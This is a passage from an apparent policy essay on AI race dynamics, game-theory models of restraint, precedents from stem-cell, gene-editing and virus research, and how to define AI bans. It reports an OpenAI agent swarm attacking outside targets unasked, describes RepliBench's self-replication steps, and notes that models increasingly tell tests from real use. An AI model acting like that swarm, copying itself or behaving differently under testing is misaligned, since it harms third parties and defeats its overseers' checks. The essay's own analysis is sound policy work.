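In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead turn the score into a probability of winning. A number they call decisiveness sets how steeply that probability rises with a lead. If one state's score is 0.2 higher after accounting for its precautions, it wins about 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 88 percent at a decisiveness of 10. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions then greatly improves the odds of winning.

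Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that risk was lowest when no team knew how skilled any team was, including itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that knowledge can be dangerous when two states discover they are nearly level, but states that discover they are far apart may compete less. On balance, they find that openness about capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own, except in highly decisive races. They cite the atomic bomb as a historical example. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

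In some races, the loser can cause a disaster too. Such a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's. AI development may well be such a race, since a company that comes second still has a powerful model.

A restrained leader also has to consider how a rival will act while it is behind. In the 2013 model, a longer lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that the effect depends on how hostile the rival is and how far behind. In its model, states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. A very hostile state that is not so far behind gambles on the technology before it understands it, because it has little other chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the rival catches up. Slowing down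 might therefore reduce the danger if it lets such a rival catch up, but might increase it if it brings a distant rival close enough to gamble.

They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. If states have been avoiding the riskiest version, a partial safety improvement may lead them to use it, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

The advantage of speed also depends on the length of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models a race as a number of development steps. Safe developers bear an extra cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback of their own. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, a race of 6 steps takes 4 rounds instead of 6, and a race of 60 steps takes 40 instead of 60. Speed matters a lot in a short race because the prize is close and is large compared with what a developer earns along the way.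 Those earnings matter more relative to the prize when the race is long. So a government's mere belief that a breakthrough is near can make it harder to win support for restraint.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. Every unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

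The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both results came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed. Because setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment is weak evidence of how people treat a danger they share. Still, the results fit the idea that people respond more to seeing a rival take risks than to the size of the danger.

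### Does anyone gain by winning?

All these models assume that winning is worth something. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this for artificial superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, losing control of the system, and undermining liberal democracy. A rival that expects to be unable to defend itself against the finished system has an obvious motive to attack before then.

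They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so each always has a reason to break an agreement.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches humans in every area. It accepts key parts of the pro-racing worldview, including the focus on national self-interest, but argues that racing still faces severe problems.

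To see which game the two sides are in, suppose that both governments in the worked example now require a safety level of at least 0.8. The leader, who is 0.2 ahead, can take complete precautions and still win. By the same kind of calculation as before, the leader's payoff rises from 0.4 with no rules to about 1, and the rival's rises from 0.2 to about 0.5. The chance of disaster falls almost to zero.

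But the rival could do better still by secretly breaking the agreement, because it would then win and get at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the country that is behind. If the leader noticed in time and dropped its own rule, though, both would be back where they started and the rival would get 0.2. Cheating would no longer be attractive, and the situation would become an assurance game. Which game it is depends partly on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing.

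A leader might also give its rival a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by leaving. When the rewards of coming first are high, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

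*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a strong argument that mutual danger need not stop a race. In standard economic theory, a competitor should delay a risky investment when a mistake would be very damaging. In the paper's model, however, players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. Suppose a state is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, and that the danger is the same whoever deploys it. Waiting then does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, so the only difference between waiting and racing is the advantage of being first.

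The case for racing depends on the belief that the rival will go ahead regardless. Katzke and Futerman think that states could come to believe otherwise. Their argument and the reply can both be right, because an assurance game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. Proving that the race is ruinous isn't enough to end it, because each government also needs some evidence that the other has stopped.

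The argument that nobody gains by winning the race is most convincing for superintelligence that its own makers might not control, and it applies to fewer capabilities than people sometimes suggest. The first country to automate the search for flaws in its enemies' software, for example, gains an advantage without much risk of destroying itself. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model for a ban on that sort of capability.

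### How long the American lead is

In the models of the race, how much a country loses by restraining itself depends on the length of the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei runs one of the competitors, so his estimate is not neutral. But it roughly matches the lag between open-weight and closed models given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is a relevant comparison because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

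The lead in hardware looks much larger. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an analysis in a policy paper that projects Huawei will have 4 percent of Nvidia's total compute capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That compares two chip companies, not two countries, but the gap is still very large. Chinese developers nevertheless stay close with much less compute.

Anthropic, an interested party, says Chinese labs smuggle chips, use American compute through data centres abroad, and systematically distil American models. It argues that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage and making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

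Three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in September 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

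Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's outputs and improve whenever the leader does, unlike in the 2013 model, where each team's skill is fixed. The leader therefore gains less by speeding up than it might seem, because some of its progress goes to the rival. It also loses less by holding back, since a follower that depends on a stronger model has nothing to copy once the leader stops releasing one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related point about companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), where he says that when Anthropic races toward superintelligence, it induces others to race as well.

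Whether a ban in the leading country also slows the follower depends on whether the follower could lead on its own. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by distilling American models, an American ban on training a certain kind of model would slow them too. If distillation is only one factor, they would continue with their own research and eventually pass the point where the Americans stopped. The evidence so far doesn't settle how much they depend on distillation, and the answer may differ from one capability to another.

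### Companies that tried to slow down

In 2026 several companies began asking to slow the AI race. Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

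A swarm of OpenAI's agents then caused a serious accident by attacking outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. Anthropic also slowed down temporarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needed all the frontier companies to pace themselves predictably and verifiably instead of making one-off decisions.

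Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

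*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but noted that the company asking to slow the race was winning it. The worked example partly supports his suspicion of self-interest. The leader gains most from a rule that binds both sides, because it can be careful and still come first. But the follower gains too, so a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be a good idea.

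In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Leicht warned that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses to slow down. President Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown, and antitrust law might stop competitors from agreeing on one. Beijing also rejected the idea, though Singer thought this could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

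On 30 November Anthropic went further by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in such a close race and said that no incident had prompted it.

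The first estimate of the effect of Anthropic's postponing one training run came from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and put the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considered a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its research during the postponement, so much of the work that leads to later models continued.

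Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If the practice continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delays are short because developers would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. That explanation is more credible than the exact figures, which deserve little confidence because they come from one forecasting model of a process that nobody has observed.

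The delay therefore helped a rival country less than it seemed to. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei says American companies have, and two or three days is less than 2 percent of it. Anthropic may have lost more ground to its American competitors, who are closer behind and might release a better model while it waits.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so other companies copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The 2013 model has no such effect, because precautions in it only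 slow a team down. In the experiment, however, an opponent's safe choice made players more likely to switch to safe development. But copying an easy practice is very different from copying a decision to stop training, and Amodei gives no example of a rival that stopped training because Anthropic had.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the United States can reduce AI's risks before it loses its lead. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume development only if the negotiations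 failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

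## What happened when countries restrained biology unequally

Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have restricted several kinds of biological research that promised large benefits, and some countries have been much stricter than others. These differences provide some evidence of how countries respond when a rival holds back, which anyone modeling a race has to assume.

### Stem cells: a limit on funding

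In 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Scientists hoped the cells would lead to new treatments, but obtaining them meant destroying a human embryo. As a compromise, President George W. Bush announced in August 2001 that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep renewing themselves), but not for creating or studying new ones. Researchers could still do both with private or state money.

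Researchers could continue their work without breaking this rule, but it was a burden. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made those lines a poor basis for treatments. A scientist who took federal money and also worked on new lines had to keep two physically separate laboratories.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how far American research fell behind. For each year up to 2007, they counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. Other countries were catching up in much of science, so a falling American share alone would have proved little. They therefore made the same count for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not affected by the policy. They estimated the policy's effect as the change in America's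 position in stem cells relative to its position in RNA interference.

By this measure, American follow-on research was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The policy can hardly have caused the drop in 2001, since Bush announced it in August and papers take at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers.

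The loss averaged about 33 percent at the top 25 American research universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, partly because they could find other funding. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers written only by Americans fell the most, while papers with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001.

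*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers in the field from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall loss to the United States. It also classified 34 other countries as having flexible rules and 10 as having constraining ones. The table gives each country's share of the world's papers.

| | Rules on embryonic stem cells | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
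|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding limits | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All flexible countries | Flexible | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constrained countries | Constrained | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | Flexible | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| South Korea | Flexible | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Israel | Flexible | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China | Flexible | 6% | 11% | 13% |
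| Germany | Constrained | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | Constrained | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The constrained countries held less than half the share in this field that they held in the other two. Israel, Singapore and South Korea did unusually well. But flexible rules weren't enough to give a country a lead, since China had them and still did worse in this field than in the others.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so even a severe loss in that period barely affects the decade's total. Both studies found that the United States recovered. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012) likewise found no decline in the American share.

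Much of the work moved within the United States. State governments provided $250 million for the field in 2007, far more than the federal government, and publications rose in the states that funded it early and fell in those that never did. California alone produced 30 percent of American papers in the field. Other work moved abroad through collaboration. American stem cell researchers worked with partners in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

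Bush's policy had its clearest effect on the creation of new stem cell lines, which was the activity it targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that Americans fell behind in this work by about 6 percent relative to their performance in the field as a whole, while countries with flexible policies specialised in it. Those countries gained papers and expertise, but the studies did not measure patents or treatments.

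A race dynamic can start from a rival's false claim as easily as from a true one. Some of the American fear of falling behind came from results that the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk had fabricated. He announced that he had made stem cell lines matched to individual patients, which alarmed American scientists about their own restrictions.

In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found a partial substitute for embryonic cells by turning ordinary body cells into cells that behave much like them, without using an embryo. Japan was one of the countries with restrictions, though that does not prove its rules prompted the discovery. In January 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paused approval of new embryonic lines while it considered whether such alternatives could replace them (NIH, 2026). It had approved its last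 new line in December 2023. The international stem cell society does not think the substitute is good enough and has asked for an end to the pause, according to Progress Educational Trust's *stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*.

### Gene-edited babies: a rule that one scientist broke

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Many countries had forbidden doctors to use it to start a pregnancy well before anyone tried. A 1997 European convention prohibited it, and from 2015 the US Congress barred the drug regulator from considering applications for it. China's health ministry banned it in its 2003 rules for fertility clinics, but no offence in the criminal code covered it.

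He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, then edited their embryos to disable a gene that the virus normally uses to enter cells. His team forged ethics review boards' approval, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The experiment led to three births.

MIT Technology Review, rather than any inspector, discovered He Jiankui's trial, finding it in a public registry in November 2018. He announced the birth of twin girls almost immediately afterwards, and the outcry led to an official investigation (Zhang, 2019, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*). Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not alerted the public. The professional norm against the experiment led to almost universal condemnation once people heard about it, but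 it did not get anyone to report him in time.

In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally. DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019) quotes the court's finding that the three lacked medical qualifications and had deliberately violated national regulations "in seeking fame and wealth". In 2021 China closed the gap in its criminal code by making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

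He Jiankui's work brought him prison and notoriety but gave China no lead in any field. No other country has visibly gained by allowing heritable genome editing either. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set conditions for such work, and lawyers have disagreed over whether the guidelines allow it.

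Countries have so far given up very little by banning edited babies. Few people yet want them, which makes the ban much easier to keep than a ban on something useful. Clinics can already help a man with HIV to have an uninfected child, and most couples who carry an inherited disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Any national advantage from edited children would also take a generation to appear. But the ban may become harder to keep. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a well-funded Californian start-up, was working towards edited babies and had considered the United Arab Emirates as a location.

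### Dangerous viruses: three pauses and a funding ban

The model for a scientific pause is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The NIH issued formal guidelines the next year and later relaxed them as experience grew. The moratorium lasted only seven months, and scientists accepted it knowing that most of the work would resume.

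Virologists tried something similar in 2012. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the political argument is only about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

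According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the leaders of the two teams and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause in making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause eventually lasted about a year. Towards the end, three leading flu researchers called for work to resume because some countries had met the conditions for it and others were close, and the countries that were ready first did not wait for the rest.

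The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents at its laboratories with anthrax and bird flu. None of the accidents involved an engineered pandemic virus. The government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). Scientists could still study natural strains, and an agency head could exempt anything urgently needed for public health or national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that the NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects.

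Some related work continued during the pause. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two ferret studies, kept looking for mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells, using a system without live virus. When the pause ended in December 2017, he planned to test the mutations' effect on viral replication (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause did not cover privately funded laboratories, which do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to one 2023 estimate.

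The most disputed case is a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China that the NIH helped to fund. Researchers there took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses and put them into another bat coronavirus. The altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the pause should have stopped this work. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change did not enhance it. The NIH reportedly agreed that the work fell outside the pause. Because the NIH had awarded the grant some months before the pause began, the dispute isn't evidence that the pause drove research to China, but it does show how a funder can keep a project going by reading the pause's definition of restricted work narrowly.

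After 2017, the health department could fund such projects again if they passed an extra review. One condition was that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of these experiments, pointed out that researchers could always meet this condition by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets.

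The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes President Trump's May 2025 order, which imposed a new suspension and gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Meanwhile, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research.

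The replacement, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It permanently bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The ban covers every kind of pathogen, as well as "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A scientist whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

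The ban still has two large gaps. It doesn't cover private research, although laboratories that also take federal money have to report it. Scientists may also design dangerous organisms on a computer, unless a country or organisation on an American list of concern is involved. The ban applies once they propose to make one.

It is hard to tell what the United States gives up. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who wanted tighter rules, worries that the wording could prove too loose or too strict. In late July,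 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the release of detailed guidance, due in mid-November.

There is also much less evidence about what foreign laboratories gained than for stem cells. If the critics are right about the danger, a country that stops this research removes only its own share of the pandemic risk, and the risk from foreign laboratories remains unless other countries stop too. Supporters of the research would add that the country also loses whatever the experiments would have taught it about the next outbreak.

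### Why AI may be harder to restrain

The stem cell case is the best measured of the three, but a limit on federal funding would do little to restrain frontier AI. Many university biologists depend on government grants, while AI companies pay for their own training runs. The federal government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, so a few states and rich donors could replace what researchers had lost. A limit on compute might be harder to get around than Bush's limit on grants, at least inside the country that imposes it, because states and donors could not so easily replace the chips and electricity needed for a frontier model.

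Military value is a bigger difference between biology and AI. No army needed embryonic stem cells or edited babies. Restraint was less reliable where biology did have military value. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Koonin's warning that military advantage tempts states to defect applies far more to AI than to stem cells.

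Stem cell treatments also take decades to reach patients, so a country that fell three years behind could catch up before much money was at stake. A new AI model can reach paying customers within months and help develop its successor. Professional norms differ too, since few biologists publicly defended He Jiankui, while AI researchers disagree deeply about whether building the most powerful systems is reckless or necessary. For all these reasons, restraint would probably work less well in AI than it did in biology, and a country could lose more from a few years of it.

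### Technologies that countries left alone

Some writers are more hopeful, based on a wider range of technologies. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists many technologies that people have slowed or abandoned despite their value, including human cloning, nuclear power and some medical research. She finds heritable editing especially striking because countries have mostly avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume.

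Countries have sometimes held back from technologies with obvious military value. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden had the scientists and reactors to build a bomb but gave up the project. However, many of the countries that held back had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and nobody has found an equivalent for AI.

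In a 1995 article based partly on interviews with nuclear weapon designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a weapon might be "uninvented", because much of the designers' skill passes from person to person and fades when they stop designing and testing. The skill of training frontier models may fade in the same way, since it depends on the experience of a few large teams, but running a model whose weights are already public does not require that skill.

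Lists of abandoned technologies include many that people gave up because they expected little from them. Such cases do not show that a country can resist something it badly wants. Early modern Japan is a more demanding test, because it used guns on a huge scale in the 1500s and then made fewer and fewer of them for two centuries. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin took this as proof that a society can turn back from a military technology. Other historians reply that the lords kept large stocks of guns and simply had no wars to fight. Even on Perrin's account, Japan could restrain itself because it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. When American warships arrived in 1853, it had to begin rearming at once.

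## How to define the thing that is banned

A ban on an AI capability can fail if its scope is unclear. People still disagree, for example, about whether the American research pause of 2014 covered the virus experiments in Wuhan. The text of an AI ban has to let an engineer work out beforehand whether a project is legal, and let an inspector prove afterwards that a project broke the ban. Legislators can aim the ban at a purpose, a product, a capability shown in tests, a training run above a compute threshold, or the hardware.

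| What the ban names | What it catches | What it misses | What proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose | Anyone who pursues the forbidden end, with any model | General-purpose models that could serve that end | Advertising, contracts, messages or logs that show intent |
| A product | The named model, immediately | Its successor, and a rival's equally capable model | Evidence that someone supplied it |
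| A capability | Any model that passes the test, however its developer made it | Abilities that the test fails to bring out | A result that other testers can repeat |
| A training run | Large projects, before they start | Dangerous models that need little compute | Records of chips, running time and electricity |
| Hardware | Anyone who owns enough chips in one place | Chips spread over many small sites, and models that already exist | Sales records and the chips themselves |

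### Purposes and products

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Koonin takes as his precedent, mostly bans chemicals according to their purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone invents it. The condition about quantities matters because intent is hard to prove. A factory with tonnes of nerve agent has broken the rule even if its managers claim to be making pesticides.

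Inspectors have no such quantity to check in an AI model. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang can use the same model to find flaws in software, so a prosecutor who has only the model has no evidence that anyone broke the ban. A ban on using AI for certain purposes works best against people who advertise what they are doing.

A government can ban a named product without addressing intent or saying what makes the product dangerous. The lack of an explanation was also the weakness of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's "Mythos class" models. Froman gives three competing explanations for the order: Anthropic may have shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, the administration may have been escalating its existing dispute with Anthropic, or outside researchers may have broken the model's safeguards and used it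 for potentially dangerous cyber work. Other developers could learn little from the order about which of their own models were at risk. To turn "Mythos class" into a general rule, the government would have to define the class by a capability or an amount of compute.

### Capabilities shown in tests

A capability ban needs a test and a score at which the ban applies. RepliBench, a set of tests built in 2025 by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, checks whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Its 86 tasks cover four steps: obtaining the model's weights, getting money and computers, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. A legislator who used these tests would still have to decide whether the ban covers a model that completes three of the four steps, or one that completes all four but only once in ten attempts.

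Such a ban applies equally to large, small and distilled models. If a model completes a forbidden task and other testers can repeat the result, it has the ability. But a failed test is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or left out a tool that a determined user would add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a failed test even weaker evidence.

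Timing is also a problem if the aim is to stop development, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer may learn that it has broken the law only after creating a model with the banned capability. Testing at intervals during training would help if the capability grows gradually enough for one of the tests to detect it in time.

### Training runs and hardware

A compute threshold can apply before training starts, because a developer can estimate the total from its plans. The standard approximation is

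training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to run the network and about four more to work out the adjustments.

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that an engineer can calculate in a minute whether a training run would exceed them. Training a model with 70 billion weights, the size Koonin gave as an example of an undetectable project, on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is under the limit of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft treaty, although inspectors would still have to approve the training. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit.

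Compute thresholds are imperfect because compute is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous at a size that would be trivial for a chatbot, so President Biden's 2023 order had a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models, a thousandth of its general one. Developers can improve a finished model by connecting it to tools or letting it work longer on each problem, neither of which adds to its training compute. They can also avoid a threshold by dividing one project into several smaller runs. California's law on frontier AI closes that gap by counting later fine-tuning and other modifications towards the total.

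A hardware rule limits who may own or operate the chips. The MIRI draft would move any cluster worth more than about $500,000, or roughly 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, into a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a realistic rate, 16 of these chips perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's inspections begin, and about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. Anyone who stayed under the hardware limit at a single site could therefore exceed the main limit in secret only very slowly.

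A hardware rule also burdens people who have no interest in the forbidden capability. A university that uses its cluster to model proteins would have to move it too.

### The EU's ban on nudification

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban defined by both purpose and capability. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Apps that undress people in photographs had been spreading for years. The practice drew the most public attention in early 2026, when users of X's chatbot Grok made large numbers of such images, including some of children, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026).

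The ban became part of a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records how member states responded in February to Spain's proposal for the ban. Ireland supported it but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws, and Finland opposed adding any new prohibitions that might delay the rest of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports a final vote of 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

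Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the wording. Under Article 5(1a), the ban applies to a provider, meaning a company that supplies the system, in either of two cases:

- producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose
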